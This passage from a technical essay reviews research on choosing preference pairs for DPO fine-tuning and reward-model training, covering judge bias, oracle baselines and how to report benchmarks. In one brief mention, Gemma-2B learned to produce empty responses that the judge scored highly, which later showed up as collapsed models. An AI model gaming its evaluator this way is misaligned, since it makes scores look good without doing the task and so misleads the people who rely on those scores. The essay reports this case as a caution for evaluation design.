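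The rules also measure the gap differently. Oh and colleagues used the implicit reward of the model being trained. In DPO, the weight of a pair in the next update is 1/(1 + exp(m)), where m is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the other. The weight is 0.5 when the two rewards are equal, 0.05 when the model favours the preferred response by 3, and 0.95 when it favours the other by 3. A pair with a large implicit gap is therefore valuable if the model ranks the two responses wrongly, but nearly worthless if it ranks them correctly.

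On one of Lin and colleagues' models, the older method did well in the first round and badly later. They attribute this to the model becoming more accurate during training, so that a rule that picks large implicit gaps increasingly selects pairs the model already ranks correctly.

DRTS and DeltaUCB instead use a separate reward model to predict the gap, so they can find differences in quality that the language model hasn't learned yet. The fixed layers of that reward model came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a published reward model already trained on preference data, and the labels used for that training don't count towards the budget. Random selection doesn't benefit from this earlier training, so the advantage over it might be smaller in a specialised field where no good reward model exists.

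The source of the labels affects what a win means. Oh and colleagues used the same judge to label the pairs and to score the trained models, and Lin and colleagues used one reward model for both. A high score in these experiments shows that the model learned to produce responses that judge rates highly, as Gemma-2B did with its empty responses. Melikidze and colleagues' benchmarks include mathematics problems with known answers, so their scores depend less on the annotator. None of these experiments collected new answers from people, who might change their minds or disagree.

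The best data may also depend on the model. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different text, and then trained each on three preference datasets. One dataset gave the highest win rate for one copy and the lowest for the other.

### Near-ties or large gaps

Zhao and Jun's oracle allocation gives near-ties a large share of the budget because their winners are the hardest to establish. In the fine-tuning experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, the selection rules whose pairs had the smallest gaps did worst, and four rules with much larger gaps did best. Both findings can be right, because a label can be informative about the size of a gap without improving a language model much.

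Suppose a proportion p of people prefer A to B, and the two responses start with equal implicit rewards. In DPO, a label for A pushes the model towards A with a weight of 0.5, and a label for B pushes it equally hard the other way. The average push towards A is

0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.5

The preference probability p differs from 0.5 by 0.01 for a 51–49 split and by 0.4 for a 90–10 split, 40 times as much. The Fisher information factor p(1 − p) is instead larger for the near-tie, at 0.25 compared with 0.09 for the clear preference. If the responses' features differ by the same amount in both pairs, the near-tie's label gives more information about the reward gap, but its average effect on the model is close to zero.

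Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) extend this idea to whole prompts in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*. They define a prompt's preference variance as the variance of the win probability over pairs of responses to it, which is close to zero if every pair is a near-tie. They prove that the size of the DPO update from a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance lowers the limit tenfold. In one experiment, training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on all of them.

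The experiment is better evidence than the proof. The limit applies to the variance under the model's own implicit rewards, but the selection method estimates the variance with a separate reward model. To connect the two, Guo and colleagues add an error term that includes twice the largest difference between the two kinds of reward. At the start of training, every implicit reward is zero, so this term is at least twice the largest score from the reward model. The error term will usually be much bigger than the variance, which can't exceed 0.25.

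Unreliable labels may also explain why DTS and MaxMinLCB did badly, since near-ties might be useful if they were labeled reliably. People's answers to close comparisons are less stable, but Melikidze and colleagues used a language model to label the pairs and set it to score without random variation, so random noise can't be the cause. The model could still make consistent mistakes, which are most likely when two responses are close. On pairs from the original UltraFeedback dataset, its choices matched the recorded preference only 77% of the time.

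Even correct labels might have taught the model little, because the responses DTS paired had average scores of 4.86 and 4.58 out of 5. A model that learned all of these preferences would mostly have learned to choose excellent responses over very good ones. DRTS pairs had average scores of 4.75 and 1.97, so they also showed the model what to avoid.

The best choice of pairs may also depend on whether they are used for fine-tuning or for training a reward model. InfoMax chose pairs with about half the average gap of random pairs. Fine-tuning on them gained only a third as much as fine-tuning on random pairs, but the reward model trained on them scored 1.9 points higher, just under the threshold for significance. DeltaQwen pairs were the best for fine-tuning and by far the worst for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward-model result to a lack of variety. When every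 pair comes from the same two language models, a reward model may learn to recognise which of them wrote a response instead of which response is better.

Variety also helps explain why both the near-tie rule and the largest-gap rule did worse than D-optimal design in Shen and colleagues' experiments. They measured how well a model ranks 500 responses, which is the closest measure in these studies to Zhao and Jun's target, the winner of every pair. For that target, choosing pairs by the size of the gap alone seems to be a mistake, whether the rule favors small gaps or large ones.

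Different targets therefore explain much of the conflict. The evidence favours comparisons with large gaps for fine-tuning with DPO, and varied comparisons for reward models. It doesn't refute the theory about near-ties, because none of these studies labelled the same near-tie many times, as the theory advises. But settling a 51–49 split takes more than 10,000 labels, so a team would need a strong reason to care about the split before paying for them.

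### What a tie with random selection can mean

None of these studies compares its methods with an oracle selection, meaning the best possible choice of pairs. Oh and colleagues use the word "oracle" for the source of their labels, GPT-5 as a judge, and Lin and colleagues likewise use it for the reward model that supplies theirs.

Without such a reference, a tie with random selection could mean either that no choice of pairs would have helped much or that the method missed a much better choice. Oh and colleagues favour the first explanation, arguing that modern language models already have most of the knowledge they need, so training on random pairs of their responses is enough.

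Their results don't establish this. They tested only one active rule, as they acknowledge, and it sometimes did much worse than random selection. When the win rate fell from 85.1% to 66.4%, the choice of pairs clearly made the results worse. A better choice than random may also have existed, as in the image experiment by Zhou and colleagues, where only the search beat random selection.

Melikidze and colleagues found that none of the three older active rules they tested beat random selection in fine-tuning. DRTS chose from the same responses, with the same judge and the same number of labels, and gained almost three times as much as random selection. If they had tested only the older rules, they might have wrongly concluded that the choice of pairs offered little to gain.

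DRTS beat random selection by 8.1 points, which shows that at least that much improvement was possible, but not how much more a better choice could have achieved. DeltaQwen scored another point higher on the same prompts, so DRTS had not reached the limit.

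## Running and reporting the benchmark

A benchmark can include from the start a reference that shows how much a method could improve, but which references are available depends on earlier decisions. It therefore helps to work in this order: fix the target and the stopping rule, define the unit of cost, choose the label source, choose the references, set the budgets and seeds, and report the results.

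### The target and the stopping rule

The target should match how the reward model will be used. The target may be the model's top pick, its ordering of whole sets of responses, or the quality of a language model trained on its scores. The choice of target can reverse a ranking of methods, as it did for DeltaQwen.

A run can end in one of three ways:

- At a fixed number of labels, which leaves accuracy to compare. This matches the way teams buy labels and works with any label source.
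- At a fixed accuracy, which leaves the number of labels to compare. This gives a saving that is easy to quote, but the figure is unreliable where the learning curve is flat. If accuracy rises by only 0.3 points between 5,000 and 8,000 labels, a lucky 0.3 points looks like a saving of 3,000 labels.
- When the method declares every winner settled, with a stated probability of error. Certificates and Zhao and Jun's lower bound are true limits only for methods that stop this way.

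For most reward models, I would fix the budget and report accuracy at several points along the way. A method that declares winners settled also needs its error rate checked. The practical algorithm that Zhao and Jun tested fits its model to all the labels so far, but their proof requires a separate set of labels for the final model, so the guarantee doesn't cover the practical algorithm. The error rate is simple to check in a simulator. With an error probability of 5%, no more than about one run in 20 should contain a wrong winner.

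### The unit of cost

Labels are the usual unit of annotation effort because they are easy to count and to compare across papers. But active methods often pick difficult comparisons, which take people longer, so a team that pays annotators by the hour should measure time instead. Suppose an active method needs 5,000 labels at 90 seconds each, while random selection needs 8,000 at 50 seconds each. The active method uses 37.5% fewer labels but takes 125 hours of annotators' time instead of 111.

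The number of generated responses matters when a method chooses from a large pool, as DRTS did with 30 responses per prompt. Computing time matters most when the labels come from an inexpensive model. A report can convert everything to money, but it should also give the raw counts, because prices change.

### Four sources of labels

| Source | Asking the same question again | References available besides all pairs | Main weakness |
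|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator with known rewards | Free, with whatever noise the designer chooses | Random baseline, certificate if answers are exact, searched subset, true oracle allocation | Real people may behave differently |
| Replay of recorded labels | Usually returns the same label | Random baseline, searched subset | Each label's noise is frozen |
| LLM judge | Inexpensive, but repeats the judge's biases | Random baseline, searched subset | The judge may not share people's preferences |
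| Fresh human answers | Possible at full price | Random baseline, searched subset retested on new labels | Cost |

Only the simulator gives the true oracle allocation, because the formula needs the true reward weights. With the other sources, a team could fit the weights to a large set of labels and calculate an allocation from the fitted weights. That allocation would be least reliable for near-ties, which take the largest share of the budget. If the true gap is 0.1 but the fitted weights give 0.05, the pair's contribution to ρ* comes out four times too large.

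A simulator makes any method that shares its assumptions look better than it is. The benchmark should therefore also test methods that assume Bradley-Terry answers on simulated annotators who break that assumption, for example by choosing the right-hand response 10% of the time without reading.

Replay uses real people's answers, but it can leak them to the selection method before it chooses a pair. Zhao and Jun wrote each pair's features as the chosen response minus the rejected one, so every true answer had the same sign. One of their baselines, selective sampling, looks for pairs with a low confidence limit. With the features in this order, it can pick out pairs that the model confidently gets wrong, which should be impossible without the labels. This didn't help the baseline much, and the greedy rule treats both signs alike, so their main result stands. Shuffling the two responses in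 each pair before selection removes the problem.

An LLM judge can label a whole pool in advance. Melikidze and colleagues had all 1.8 million of their responses scored first, so they could test any selection rule without running the judge again. They used a judge to make large controlled comparisons affordable and don't present it as a full replacement for people.

Collecting fresh human answers is the best way to test a method, but also the hardest to repeat. At $1.30 per label, comparing one method with random selection costs $13,000 if each uses 5,000 labels, and 20 repetitions with new labels would cost $260,000. It is cheaper to develop the method on a simulator, test it on replayed labels or a judge, and buy human answers once, to compare the final method with the random baseline.

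### When a judge's errors stop cancelling out

An LLM judge that agrees with people on average can still mislead an active method. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to how active selection changes the mix of comparisons.

Suppose people don't care about length, so they choose the longer of two responses half the time. A judge chooses the longer one 60% of the time on coding prompts and 40% of the time on everyday questions. If the pool has equal numbers of both, the judge chooses the longer response half the time overall, and a reward model trained on its labels correctly gives length a weight of zero. But if an active method takes 80% of its comparisons from coding, the judge chooses the longer response 56% of the time. The reward model then favours length, with a weight of ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24, even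 though neither the people nor the judge changed.

The important quantity, in general, is the average over the selected comparisons of the judge's error multiplied by the difference in features. The error is the judge's probability of choosing the first response minus the probability for people. This average can be zero in the pool but far from zero in the selection. Checking the judge against people on a random sample of the pool doesn't rule this out, because the sample reflects the mix of comparisons in the pool rather than in the selection.

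Du and colleagues correct for the judge's errors by modelling them. A person's choice depends on x · θ, where x is the difference in features and θ holds the reward weights. The judge's choice depends on x · θ + w · a, where w describes the kind of comparison on which the judge deviates and a is the size of the deviation. The method learns w from earlier comparisons that both people and the judge have labelled, then estimates θ and a together from new human and judge labels.

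Some judge labels say little about θ because a bias would explain them equally well. The information that remains is

A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ

where A is the apparent information about the reward weights, D is the information about the bias, and C measures the overlap between the two. In the example, w is +1 for coding prompts and −1 for everyday questions. An equal mix has no overlap and keeps all the information about length. The 80–20 mix keeps 1 − (0.8 − 0.2)², or 64%. A selection of nothing but coding prompts keeps none, because a real preference for length and a bias towards it would produce the same labels. Only human labels could then separate them.

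Their selection rule, Nuisance-Adjusted Optimal Design (NAOD), chooses which comparisons to give the judge so that the most useful information remains after this adjustment. It gives more weight to errors in θ that would change the responses of a language model trained on the reward. The rule picks the selection with the lowest calculated risk. Du and colleagues prove that, for large samples and a correct description of the bias, no estimator can do better than the calculated risk for a given selection, and that one of their estimators achieves it.

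The condition about the bias matters because a reference calculated from the wrong model can look better than the true optimum and still be useless. In one simulation, a model that ignored the judge's bias predicted a risk of 0.39, but the actual risk was 27.6. The correct model predicted 0.69, and the actual risk was 0.70.

Learning the bias also takes data. In a simulation with 960 new human labels and 960 new judge labels, NAOD did worse than the same rule without the adjustment when w was learned from only 240 or 480 earlier comparisons. The two rules did about equally well with 960 earlier comparisons, and NAOD did better with 1,920.

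The main test used records from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. The archive had 49,635 usable comparisons, with the recorded verdicts of 17 LLM judges. Each run had 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels, and the selection rules chose only the comparisons for the judge. These are averages over all judges, 15 combinations of budgets and 15 random splits of the data:

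| Method | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| New human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Random selection | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Most uncertain pairs | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD's rule without the adjustment | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Regret measures how much worse a language model would do by following the learned reward instead of a reference reward fitted to separate human labels. NAOD's regret was 29% lower than without the adjustment. Both versions used the same final estimator, which models the bias, so this gain comes from the selection alone. The gain tended to be larger for judges whose biases overlapped more with the reward features. NAOD's regret was also 19% lower than that of D-optimal design, but this advantage disappeared at two of the largest budgets.

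The adjustment barely changed accuracy, adding about six correct predictions per 10,000, and NAOD's lead over random selection was within the margin of error. Du and colleagues point out that accuracy changes only when a predicted probability crosses 50%, so it misses smaller improvements. Even so, D-optimal design had half the regret of random selection but slightly lower accuracy, so the ranking of the two methods depends on which measure is reported.

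The budgets also leave out 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels. At $1.30 each, the human labels alone would cost about $11,150, compared with $42 to $666 for the new labels. The comparison between selection rules is still fair because every method used the same earlier data. But the reference reward was fitted to human labels from this set, so a team that owned them could have used the reference model instead. The experiment supports NAOD as a way to choose judge labels when suitable earlier data exist, but provides little evidence about the total cost of starting without them.

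### References, budgets and seeds

Every benchmark needs a random-selection baseline with the same learning algorithm, tuning effort and number of labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares active and random versions of five algorithms. Active selection improved three of them, but not the paper's own. Comparing that algorithm only with its rivals would have hidden this. The paper's one-sided tests could detect only improvement from active selection. A two-sided test is safer, since active selection sometimes does harm.

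The other references depend on the label source and the target. An oracle allocation suits a simulator with repeated noisy labels. For a neural network and recorded labels, a searched subset with the corrections for luck is the practical choice. The report can include the all-pairs figure to describe the pool.

Choosing the budget after seeing the results makes it easy to favour one method. Werner and colleagues decided beforehand to end each run when a practical method reaches 99% of the accuracy that the full dataset gives, or when the best practical method has improved by less than 2% over the last fifth of the run. The first condition requires a fully labelled pool, so a team buying new labels has to base its budgets on a pilot or on the money available.

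They also show that rankings based on only a few runs can be misleading. When they recalculated their rankings twice, each time with three runs drawn from the 50 available, one method moved by more than four places out of 12 on the same dataset. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the difference between two methods' mean scores has a standard error of 0.9 points with three runs each and 0.35 with 20.

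Werner and colleagues use separate seeds for the selection method, the data and the model. With a single seed, an extra random draw by one selection method can give its model different starting weights from the others. Pairing runs that start from the same weights makes the comparison more precise. Du and colleagues also compared methods within each of their 15 splits, but those splits reuse one archive, so they are not fully independent and the reported intervals may be too narrow.

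Benchmark reports should also say how the datasets were chosen. For tabular data, Werner and colleagues looked for datasets on which most active methods clearly beat random selection. This choice helps to rank the methods but probably overstates what a new user would gain from them.

### A worked report

The following numbers are invented. A simulator has a pool of 100,000 pairs, and the benchmark counts the labels needed to reach a fixed accuracy.

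| | Random selection | Method | Oracle allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | 8,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Saving against all pairs | 92% | 95% | 98% |
| Saving against random | 0% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Ratio to the oracle | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Share of the gap closed | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The share of the gap closed is

(random − method) / (random − oracle) = (8,000 − 5,000) / (8,000 − 2,000) = 50%

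Measured by their savings against all pairs, the method and random selection both look excellent and almost the same. The figure that matters to a buyer is the 3,000 labels saved against random selection, worth $3,900 at $1.30 per label, less any extra cost of selection. The ratio and the share are more useful to a researcher deciding whether to look for a better method.

Their meaning depends on the oracle figure:

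| Labels needed by the oracle | Random's ratio | Method's ratio | Share of the gap closed | Labels between method and oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,900 | 1.6 | 1.02 | 97% | 100 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 2.5 | 50% | 3,000 |
| 200 | 40 | 25 | 38% | 4,800 |

If the oracle needs 4,900 labels, the method needs only slightly more. Matching the oracle would save another $130, so the team would do better to look for cheaper labels or better features.

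If the oracle needs only 200 labels, the method may be poor, or the oracle may be using information that no method could have. One way to find out is to collect 500 labels in a pilot, estimate the reward weights, and calculate an allocation from the estimates. If this reaches the target accuracy with 1,500 labels in total, a method can close most of its gap with the oracle. If it needs 4,500, most of the gap probably comes from not knowing the rewards.

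When the oracle figure is small, the share of the gap changes much less than the ratio. The share can't fall below 37.5%, the saving against random selection, even if the oracle needs no labels. A report should give both measures and the label counts used to compute them.

The same report should state the target, the stopping rule, the label source, the number of seeds, the spread of the results and any earlier labels the method relied on. If the experiment trains a language model, it should include a test the judge doesn't control, such as the standard benchmarks that revealed the collapsed models in Oh and colleagues' experiments.

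### Warning signs

Some results should prompt a further check before anyone publishes them:

- The saving grows with the pool. If the invented pool had a million pairs and the label counts stayed the same, the method's saving against all pairs would rise from 95% to 99.5%, and random selection's from 92% to 99.2%. The check is to rerun both on pools of different sizes and compare them with each other.
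- A method beats the "optimum". The reference may be a searched subset or a greedy solution, neither of which is a true limit. The method may also have stopped without proving its result, or used information from outside the labels. If the method's result holds up on new seeds and new test data, its selection should become the reference.
- The gain vanishes on fresh labels. New annotators should label a sample of the pairs that the method chose and a sample of random pairs. If the new answers match the recorded ones much less often for the method's pairs, the gain may depend on how the first annotators happened to answer. Retraining on the new labels settles the question.
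- The gain vanishes on another target. A method that improves the top pick but not the order of the other responses may still be useful, but the claim should name the target.
- Repeated labels disagree. Asking 200 comparisons twice costs $260 for the second round and measures an agreement rate near 80% to within about six points. The sample should include pairs that the method chose, because a rule that favours near-ties will collect less reliable labels than a random sample suggests. Some repeats should go to the same people and some to others, to separate changes of mind from lasting disagreement.

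### When to leave out the oracle

An oracle figure is worth reporting only if it is precise enough to change how a reader judges the method. If the oracle in the invented example could plausibly need anywhere from 200 to 4,900 labels, the method would have closed between 38% and 97% of the gap. That would tell a reader little beyond the 37.5% saving against random selection. The range will often be that wide when the true rewards are unknown, when the search was still improving when it stopped, or when people's answers change so much that the target is in doubt.

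In these cases, the report should give only the comparison with random selection and a measure of label reliability, such as split-half reliability. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people judge advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly divides its human labels into random halves and estimates people's preferences from each half. The reliability was 0.975 when the advertising carried a label and 0.966 when it didn't. According to the paper, these figures are not an upper limit on human performance.

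High split-half reliability also doesn't mean that individual labels are reliable. If 60% of people prefer A to B, close to 60% will prefer A in each of two groups of a thousand, but two people picked at random will agree only 52% of the time. A reward model trained on one label per comparison depends on individual answers, so the report should also include the agreement rate for repeated comparisons.
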